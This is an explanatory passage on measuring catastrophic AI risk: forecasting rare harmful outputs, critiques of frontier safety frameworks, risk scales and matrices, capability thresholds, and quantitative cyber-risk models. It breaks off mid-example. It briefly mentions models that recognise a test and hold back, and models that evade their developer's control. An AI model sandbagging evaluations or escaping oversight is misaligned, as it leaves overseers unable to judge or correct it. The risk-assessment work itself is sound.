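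### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test that finds no failures still contains more information than the number of trials. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on the hundredth try. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a given prompt will produce the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A simple count of failures will usually be zero both for a prompt with a probability of one in a hundred and for a prompt with a probability of one in a trillion. The researchers use the differences between these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts.

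Researchers first estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero, and plot the ten highest scores against their rarity on a logarithmic scale. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect these points to lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to have appeared in the test.

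Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 100 chance. The number of zeros in the odds halves, from four to two, when the prompt is ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the number halves again with each further tenfold step. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then produce a dangerous answer one time in ten, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one time in three. Testers who asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers.

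Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the others must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. To save computing time, most of these experiments used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence as a stand-in for a dangerous answer. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers also gave good forecasts.

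The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, that attackers don't adapt to the model, and that the line stays straight well beyond the data. The researchers checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They expected the line to hold for larger numbers, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means forecasting for a million times as many prompts as were tested.

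Later tests of the approach have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reported reliable forecasts when using 30% of its 7,725 prompts to predict the rest. But this was an easy test, because the prompts were 25 rewordings each of 309 questions, so a random split would probably put versions of the same question in both groups. The forecast also covered only about twice as many prompts as it was based on.

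Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts from real users that carried a "toxic" label, and forecast the highest chance that any prompt would make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that this can happen if the trend bends upwards beyond the test data, or if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If only one user in a million writes in a particular dialect, 1,000 test prompts will probably contain none of it. And if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts has little to do with its behaviour in that dialect, no forecasting method based only on ordinary prompts can help. They therefore tried retraining the models to make their failures easier to forecast. This worked well in artificial settings but had a smaller effect on the real prompts.

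Small samples can also produce patterns that aren't there. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly a model's most toxic answers become rarer as toxicity increases. Adding noise to the model's input seemed to have a large effect on this rate with 2,000 prompts, but the effect was 30 times smaller with 30,000. The smaller sample was misleading because only the most toxic 5% of answers counted, which left 100 data points. It had still passed a standard check of whether the data fit the statistical model.

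These forecasts are more useful for warning of danger than for showing that a model is safe. If a forecast predicts a dangerous answer within the first day of use, the company has a good reason to fix the problem before release. The company still has to consider what kinds of prompt it didn't test, even when the forecast predicts no dangerous answers.

### Do safety frameworks claim too much?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies write as if their tests were much better than they are. They published the essay with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, although they speak for themselves and not for the whole institute. They examined five company frameworks, the latest from March 2025. (OpenAI has since replaced the version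 they read.)

Collman and colleagues' central complaint is that companies treat a test as an upper bound on what a model can do, when it gives only a lower bound. A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but if the model fails, someone else may still get it to succeed. To make the point, they add the missing words to the companies' own sentences. For instance, where Google DeepMind refers to models that pose severe risks, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". They found that no framework properly allowed for *false negatives*, cases where a model has a dangerous ability and the tests miss it, and that none described a process for assigning probabilities.

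Under one proposal, companies would publish their estimate of the total risk, how often their tests would miss something, how reliable their safeguards are and how much remaining risk they would accept. They could include guesses, even "a 5% chance of catastrophe by a route we haven't thought of". A rough figure would still be useful because a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions.

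The complaint about false negatives is hard to rebut. Anyone who reports a clean test can easily calculate 3/n, and leaving it out makes the result look stronger than it is. The demand for a total is more debatable, since readers may mistake a guess about unknown risks for a measurement once it appears in an official report. But a company can label the guess as a guess, and if it releases the model, it is already acting as though the total risk were low enough.

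A company could reply that it doesn't have to prove that its model will behave well in billions of conversations if it can show that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing. This needs much less evidence. A few attempts at a task can show that a model isn't able to do it, provided the model is trying, while no number of observed conversations would show that it will never misbehave. If a model fails a task five times in a row, testers can rule out a success rate of 50%, because a model that good would fail all five attempts only about 3% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 attempts, which is still far fewer than three billion. And if an attack has ten essential steps, a model that can't help with one of them can't carry out the whole attack alone.

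Companies distinguish claims about what a model can do from claims about what it tends to do. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and makes separate claims about harmful tendencies. It lists as a limitation that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

The reply is a good one for a weak model, but as Collman and colleagues point out, five failed attempts prove little if the testers used poor prompts, or if the model recognised the test and held back. The argument also no longer works once a model can do the dangerous thing. The company then has to show that its safeguards will hold and that the model won't misuse the ability, which requires evidence about very rare failures.

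## Choosing the levels of the scale

Suppose the company with the virus test estimates that its model adds a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an attack that kills about 100 people. The company could publish that figure, give a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or call the risk "moderate". It could also leave out the chance of an attack and report only that the model has reached the second of three levels for help with biological weapons.

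The choice matters because some scales allow calculations that others don't.

| Kind of scale | Example | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Moderate" | Put risks in order |
| Bands of numbers | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year | Add risks up roughly and compare them with a numerical limit |
| Probability distribution | A 90% chance that the yearly rate is 1 in a million, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100 | Average over the uncertainty and see how wrong the best guess could be |
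| Frequency-fatality curve | The yearly chance of at least 10, 1,000 or 100,000 deaths | Compare frequent small accidents with rare huge ones |
| Capability levels | "Can help a novice make a known weapon" | Choose safeguards without estimating a risk |

### Words and bands of numbers

"High" is worse than "moderate", but the words alone don't show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. The company therefore can't tell whether ten moderate risks add up to more than one high risk, or whether a filter that turns a high risk into a moderate one does more good than a filter that turns a moderate risk into a low one. Some organisations number their levels from 1 to 5 and average the numbers, which makes little sense because the numbers only rank the levels. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) explains the pitfalls of such scales and argues for numerical ranges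 and probability distributions instead.

Bands let a company add up risks roughly. If a model poses ten separate risks, each with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of them happens in a year is between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. That range is wide, but the company can still compare it with a limit.

Many companies will want to keep using words, because managers and the public find them easier to read. These companies need to define each word numerically, and existing conventions differ. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 33%, while US intelligence analysts use it for 20 to 45%. A one in a million event would be "unlikely" in a climate report, but in an intelligence report it would fall below even "almost no chance", which starts at 1%.

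Neither convention would help much with catastrophes, because nearly every probability that a company might consider tolerating is below 1% and would fall under the lowest phrase. In a more useful scale, each band is ten times lower than the one above it. The company might use "possible" for a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, "unlikely" for 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, "very unlikely" for 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and further phrases below that. It also has to state the period that each probability covers, because a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1 in 100 over ten years.

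The best cut-offs are the risk levels at which the company would change what it does. If it would pay for another safeguard at a risk of 1 in 500 but not at 1 in 5,000, a single band shouldn't contain both. The company's plans then affect how its scientists report their measurements, but this does little harm if the company fixes the bands in advance, like the limit itself, and the scientists publish their original estimate next to the band.

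### Levels of severity

American law offers a cut-off for severity. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The July draft of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, used the same figures. Anthropic's proposal also uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Congress has not settled the matter. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted a revised FRONTIER Act among three serious frontier AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

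The July draft limits what counts towards those figures. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving weapons help that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 60 people on 60 different days, the deaths would not count, because they would be separate incidents and the conduct isn't on the list. The draft also doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage.

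A company that copies the two figures into its scale as a single severity level adopts the value judgement that 50 deaths are as bad as $1 billion of damage, which works out at $20 million per death. It also adopts the judgement that a serious injury is as bad as a death.

With one cut-off, the scale has only two levels, and a hospital attack that killed 60 people would be in the same one as a pandemic that killed 60 million. A company can keep the legal line and add cut-offs above it at 500 deaths, 5,000, 50,000 and so on, which would put the hospital attack in the first level above the line. Most estimates of AI catastrophes couldn't support steps much finer than tenfold. If the top level covers everything above a million deaths, human extinction gets the same rating as a bad pandemic.

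### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

A *risk matrix* is a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red. National and military standards encouraged organisations to adopt these tables, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) pointed out that little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

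Even the smallest matrix has this problem. In this example, likelihood and loss each run from 0 to 1, where a loss of 1 is the worst on the scale, and a cut at 0.5 on each makes four cells. Risks above 0.5 on both measures get the top rating, risks below 0.5 on both get the bottom rating, and risks in the other two cells get a middle rating. The true order of the risks is the order of their *expected loss*, which is likelihood multiplied by loss, or the average loss if the situation could repeat many times.

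A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a loss of 0.51 gets the top rating, and its expected loss is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26. A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a loss of 1.0 gets the middle rating, but its expected loss is 0.49. A company that worked through its risks in order of rating would start with the first risk, even though its expected loss is about half that of the second.

Cox showed that matrices can do worse than chance when severe harms are less likely than mild ones, so this error is not always a rare accident at the edge of a cell. Suppose that likelihood and loss add up to 0.75 for every risk on a list. A risk with 0.375 on both measures gets the bottom rating and has an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a loss of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 gets the middle rating, although its expected loss is only 0.09. Every bottom-rated risk on this list has a larger expected loss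 than every middle-rated one, so given one risk from each group, tossing a coin would be a better way to pick the larger than using the ratings. Lists of AI risks probably have the same general pattern, since the worst harms are, one hopes, the least likely.

Cox also worked out what a matrix needs in order to agree with the numbers. A blog post on managing projects, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains the result in plain language. The conditions look modest:

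- Every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating.
- A tiny change in likelihood or loss shouldn't move a risk straight from the bottom rating to the top.
- Risks of about the same size should, as far as possible, get the same rating.

A matrix that meets all three must give the bottom rating to every cell in its lowest row and left-hand column, because those cells include risks with almost no likelihood or loss. On a five-by-five matrix with evenly spaced cuts, a 19% chance of the worst possible loss would therefore get the bottom rating, which would be hard to justify to the public.

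The problem is smaller when each likelihood or severity band starts at ten times the value of the band below it. The bands can be numbered from the bottom, and each risk rated by adding its two band numbers. Two risks in the same cell can still differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100, and a risk can have almost ten times the expected loss of another rated one point higher. But a risk rated at least two points higher always has the larger expected loss, except where a band has no upper or lower limit. A company could therefore rely on rating differences of two points or more and go back to the original estimates for smaller ones.

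### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced or have an agenda. But he finds that they help a workshop reach a timely result. They keep participants on track, help them treat similar risks alike, and start arguments that are sometimes more useful than the rating itself.

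Talbot also objects to how critics test risk matrices. He says they study badly defined matrices without the information that people normally bring to them, and he compares this to finding a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug. He thinks many readers wrongly take Cox's article as condemning matrices in general.

This is a fair argument for holding the meeting, since a virologist and a security engineer who disagree about which row a risk belongs in will probably learn something by explaining why. It is a weaker argument for using the resulting colour to decide on a release. Even a perfectly run workshop could put the two risks in Cox's example in the wrong order, because the error comes from the table itself. The company can use a matrix to organise the discussion and use the numbers to make the decision.

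### Distributions and Farmer's curve

A band shows roughly how large a risk is, but not how the probability is spread within the band or beyond it. Suppose specialists think there is a 90% chance that the yearly rate of some catastrophe is 1 in a million, and a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the problem and the rate is 1 in 100. Their most likely figure is 1 in a million, but their average is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that they are wrong, which a company would leave out if it published only the most likely figure.

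A full *probability distribution* keeps this information, but somebody has to supply the probabilities, and for the worst AI harms the 10% in this example would be little more than a guess. Publishing the guess is still useful, because readers can see that the conclusion depends on it and try a different number.

Distributions of this kind describe uncertainty about one rate, but a nuclear reactor could have many different accidents. Safety reviews had concentrated on the "maximum credible accident", the worst one that experts considered believable. In the 1960s F. R. Farmer, who worked on safety at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, argued for considering the whole range, including smaller, much more probable accidents.

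Farmer drew a graph with the size of an accident along the bottom and its frequency up the side, and a line across it to separate acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. Roughly, if one accident was twice as bad as another, it had to be half as frequent or rarer. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten, a rule like this produces a straight line:

frequency × sizeᵃ = constant

With a = 1, every point on the line has the same expected loss. With a = 2, an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare, which suits people who think one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The position of the line depends on how much risk is acceptable, but the axes are useful even without a line.

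Later engineers turned the graph into the *frequency-fatality curve*, or F-N curve, which gives the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least N people. Here is how an assessor would calculate one for an imaginary AI system with three possible accidents:

| Deaths (N) | Yearly chance of this accident | Yearly chance of at least N deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1.0101% | 0.1 |
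| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0101% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

The third column adds up the chances from the bottom of the table, so the figure for at least 10 deaths includes all three accidents. The last column totals 0.3 expected deaths a year. A system with a 3 in 10 million chance a year of killing a million people has the same total, and so does one that kills three people every ten years. Most people would want to know which of these systems they were living with, and they could tell from the curve.

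The curve is only as reliable as its right-hand end, where an AI company would have no accident records to use. A neatly drawn line could hide how weak the reasoning behind it is, so the best version would show a range around each point.

### Levels defined by what a model can do

Frontier developers mostly avoid these difficulties by leaving likelihood out of their scales. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared features.

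Anthropic published an early scale of this kind in 2023, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), taking the name and structure from laboratory biosafety levels. As *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) describes, the original policy required stricter safety and security measures at each level as models became more capable. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. A single number described both the model and its protections, which was confusing, and Anthropic later separated them, using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and ASLs to describe the safeguards it needed.

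The three leading developers' 2025 frameworks show how differently companies can divide up the same danger. These were their levels for help with chemical and biological weapons:

| Company and edition | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": meaningfully helps people with basic training create a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
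| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme that already has experts |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

Moving up a level had different consequences at each company. At OpenAI, a model that reached High needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reached Critical also needed them during development. At Anthropic, a model that crossed a threshold needed the next set of protections against misuse and theft. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached a threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, needed a *safety case* (a structured argument that it was safe enough) before general release.

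By September 2026, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for these weapons so that the lower one concerned known weapons and the higher one concerned novel weapons. This division is closer to OpenAI's, but the two companies could still judge the same model differently despite the similar wording. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research.

### Why the levels don't match

The names of levels can mislead readers who compare companies. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, from "low" to "critical", but the 2025 revision dropped the bottom two, so "High" is now the lowest. A reader who saw one company call its model "High" and another say its model had reached "level 1" might assume the first was more dangerous, even though both models could be at the lowest level of their company's scale.

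The companies also measure help against different baselines. Suppose a model helps a biology graduate make a known toxin much more easily than with 2021 tools, but only slightly more easily than with other AI models on the market. OpenAI, which uses a 2021 baseline, would count all of that help, while a company that asked how much expected harm the model added to today's world might count very little of it.

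Google DeepMind's level also includes a judgement about harm, while the other two describe abilities. To apply it properly, an assessor needs some idea of who would use the help and what they would do with it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses even more on harm, starting with specific catastrophic outcomes in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members' frameworks differ in their risks, threat models and thresholds.

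Even within one company, two levels with the same name may represent very different amounts of risk. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it can help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches High for biology if it can help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. The definitions don't imply that these are equally risky, so "High" is better read as a signal to add safeguards than as a measurement of risk.

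None of these levels measures the residual risk. A model that has reached OpenAI's High level and has excellent safeguards could easily be less dangerous than a weaker model released without any. The EU code pushes companies to say more by demanding clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five developers' frameworks with this demand. But companies can still try to meet it with capability levels. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample document for developers, defines an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" as one where the risk would be unacceptable *without* adequate safeguards. A company could therefore place its model in that tier and still be justified in releasing it with adequate safeguards.

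### Proposals for a shared scale

If every company has its own scale, nobody can add up their risks, although the public is exposed to the total. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same disaster, the combined chance is about 1 in 100. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a meeting held partly because of this problem, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

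A *risk tier*, in their sense, is a category of expected harm with safeguards chosen in advance. They want tiers stated as "X% chance of Y harm" wherever the evidence allows. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. These figures only illustrate the format, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe would be far above what any nuclear regulator allows.

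They think cybersecurity is the best place to start. The field has mature methods and existing systems for reporting attacks, and small harms will probably appear before large ones, because a model will be able to break into weak systems before well-defended ones. Assessors could check their estimates against those early attacks. Biology offers less feedback of this kind, since a series of small engineered outbreaks may not precede a large one.

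Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios where numbers would have unacceptably large errors. The complete disaster would define the top tier, and partial versions the lower ones. They would use capability levels only where scenarios also fail. They recommend a safety buffer for every kind of tier, with larger buffers in the higher tiers, so that measurement error doesn't put a dangerous model in too low a tier.

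This order of preference is sensible, but it would leave the shared scale with some of the faults of the present ones. A "dangerous" rating would be based on a calculation for cyberattacks but on a hypothetical scenario for loss of control, and nobody could say whether the two represented equal risk. Caputo and colleagues' sample tier names, which run from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", also combine the estimate of the risk with the decision whether to accept it. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-offs depend on how much risk society will tolerate, and say that governments and public deliberation should settle that question, although companies currently do.

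*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a more recent American proposal, is an unsigned policy paper that was circulating in November. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for a *common hazard scale*. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

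The paper's models are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both show that a short scale can work for decades across many organisations. (They run in opposite directions, since Category 1 covers the most dangerous nuclear facilities and biosafety level 1 covers the safest microbes.) But both depend on facts that inspectors can establish. The nuclear categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a building holds, which inspectors can measure. A laboratory's biosafety level depends largely on which organism it handles, and inspectors will seldom disagree about which organism that is.

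An AI model has no such inventory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a different US plan, reports that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber capability and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It predicts that developing methods and certified assessors will take several years. If that is right, agencies could publish a set of levels in six months, but two examiners might still assign the same model to different levels.

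A rough shared scale could still be useful. If the agencies specified the user, the baseline, the task and the test conditions for each level, companies would at least be measuring the same thing, and the examiners' disagreements would show which definitions needed revising. Other governments are also writing grading schemes. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks. Without some agreement between countries, governments' scales could end up as mismatched as companies' scales are now.

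## Placing an AI system on the scale

After choosing a scale, a company needs a risk model to work out where its AI system belongs on that scale. A risk model connects test results to harm. For misuse, it usually multiplies the number of people who attempt a harmful act by how often they try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage each success does.

Published examples are scarce. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) offer a general six-step method adapted from nuclear power and other hazardous industries.

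### A worked example

Assessors first choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For example, criminal groups might attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Second, the assessors break the scenario into quantities that a specialist could estimate. These are the number of groups, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attempt, and the damage from a successful attack. In this example, the stages are getting into the company's network, spreading to the important machines, and locking the files and backups before anybody notices. Each chance applies to a group that has got through the earlier stages, so the assessors can multiply the three to get the chance that an attempt succeeds.

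Deciding how finely to divide an attack into stages is hard. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but a list of narrow stages leaves out any route the assessors didn't think of. An expert asked only whether a group would get in might allow for those routes without naming them.

Third, the assessors estimate every quantity for a world without AI, using incident reports, crime statistics and case studies. Murray and colleagues also have specialists review these figures. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, they gave one specialist twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the reasoning, and he objected to all three.

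Fourth, the assessors choose a test result to represent the AI's ability at each stage. Murray and colleagues use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers can run on many AI models. They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five. Fifth, they ask experts what each quantity would be if criminals had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty. Once the experts have answered for every level, a company can run the benchmark on a new AI model and look up the estimates for the level it reaches.

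These are the invented figures for the ransomware example:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Yearly damage if AI changed everything except this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 | $144 million |
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 6 | $96 million |
| Chance of getting in | 0.5 | 0.6 | $120 million |
| Chance of spreading | 0.4 | 0.5 | $115 million |
| Chance of locking files and backups | 0.25 | 0.4 | $90 million |
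| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | $144 million |

Without AI, the groups make 400 attempts a year. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%, so 20 attempts succeed and cause $40 million of damage. With AI, they make 600 attempts, and the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. That gives 72 successes and $144 million of damage. The marginal risk is the difference, $104 million a year.

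The chance of locking the files affects the marginal risk more than the other three figures that change. If AI gave no help with this stage, the marginal risk would be $50 million instead of $104 million. A company that could run only one more test should probably test how much AI helps with locking the files.

But the most important assumption may be the number of criminal groups, which didn't change. Easier attacks would probably attract more criminals, and 300 groups would cause $432 million in damage. With 100 groups, the damage would be only $360 million even if they never failed to lock the files. More attackers can keep raising the damage even after the probability of success reaches its maximum of 1.

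### Turning opinions into a range

The sixth step combines the estimates, which assessors first have to collect through *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert answers alone, the group discusses the answers, and then each expert can revise their own. For every question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

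Suppose one expert's best guess for the chance of locking the files is 0.4, and she is 80% sure that the true figure is between 0.25 and 0.55. The assessors turn her answer into a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible she finds each value between 0 and 1. Someone who had no opinion beforehand and then saw six of 15 attempts succeed would have almost exactly the same curve. A more confident expert with the same best guess might have a much narrower curve, equivalent to seeing 60 of 150 attempts succeed.

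For quantities that can be larger than 1, such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a stretched version called the PERT distribution. Its average is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely damage is $1 million but the curve runs from $0.5 million to $7.5 million, the average is $2 million. An assessor who multiplied everyone's best guesses would use $1 million and get a risk estimate half as large as it should be.

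*Monte Carlo simulation* combines the curves. A computer picks a random value from each curve, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats. One round might have five attempts per group, chances of 0.55, 0.48 and 0.31, and damage of $1.4 million per success, which comes to $57 million for 100 groups. The next might have seven attempts, chances of 0.66, 0.53 and 0.46, and damage of $3.1 million, which comes to $349 million.

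After thousands of rounds, the company can count how many results fell in each band of its scale. It might report a 60% chance that the yearly damage is between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 40% chance that it is lower. These probabilities place the system on the scale, and comparing them with a limit is a separate step.

This range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. That variation hardly matters when 72 attacks succeed every year, but it matters a lot for a disaster that happens about once a century, because the damage is zero in most years and enormous in one. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks where rare, extreme losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling those separately. Most of the worst harms on an AI company's list are of this kind.

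### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. These range from amateurs sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving away money or passwords, to espionage by the most capable governments. The paper takes the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It measures all harm in dollars, and assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve.

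The estimates are based on two benchmarks, chosen from more than 20. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles like those in security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests whether an AI model can write a convincing phishing email, so the estimates for that stage had to be extrapolated from hacking skill.

The researchers compared three levels of AI: no AI, the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical model that could solve every task on Cybench and BountyBench. The October 2025 level corresponded to solving 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

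The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone had ten quantities with five levels of difficulty each. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

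In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with October 2025 AI than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. The estimates were higher still for the hypothetical model that could solve every task. No single quantity explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. In the PERT example, an expert who kept $1 million as the most likely damage but narrowed the range to $0.5 million to $1.5 million would cut the average from $2 million to $1 million. This would halve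 the estimated risk even though the expert still thought a typical attack was just as bad. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI made those attacks less dangerous, and the same problem may have lowered some of the other estimates.

The researchers compared human and simulated experts on the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Eight of the nine results come from simulated experts, who gave much lower answers than people in the one scenario where both were compared.

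The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third of the figure without AI, and seems to have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their "state of the art" is now well out of date. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Claude Mythos model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, autonomously found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Assessors can use the existing estimates for a stronger AI model, but only up to the difficulty of the hardest benchmark task. The estimates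 can't distinguish a model that just manages every task from one that is far more capable.

### Choosing the baseline

The $104 million in the worked example is the marginal risk measured against a world without AI. If criminals already use a rival company's AI model and cause $140 million of damage a year, the new model adds only $4 million.

The smaller figure is the right one for predicting the effect of the company cancelling its release, since criminals would keep using the rival's model. But if every company compares its model with the others', each can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero while AI as a whole adds about $100 million of damage a year.

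*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that most frontier safety frameworks compare new models with existing AI instead of with people or tools that don't use AI. This creates the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds little risk over the last one while the total risk grows. A company can avoid the problem by reporting the marginal risk against both baselines, along with the total. The total matters because the choice of baseline doesn't change the $144 million that the victims lose.

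These figures don't account for safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 50 of the 100 groups from getting any useful help. Those 50 would still attack as they did before AI and cause $20 million of damage, while the other 50 would cause $72 million. The residual risk would be $92 million, or $52 million more than without AI. To calculate this, the company has to know how many groups would get past the filter, which it can't work out from a break rate per attempt.

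### Updating the estimate

Jackson and colleagues recommend estimating risk with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each point, or *node*, represents something uncertain, such as the quality of malicious software that an AI model can write. Arrows show which nodes affect which others, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its causes can take. When assessors learn something new about one node, a computer updates the probabilities for the rest.

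Suppose the assessors think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model can write expert-level malicious software. If it can, the chance of locking a victim's files is 0.4, and if it can't, the chance is 0.25, so the average is just under 0.3. The model then passes a test that 90% of capable models pass, but so do 20% of the others. The probability that the model is capable becomes:

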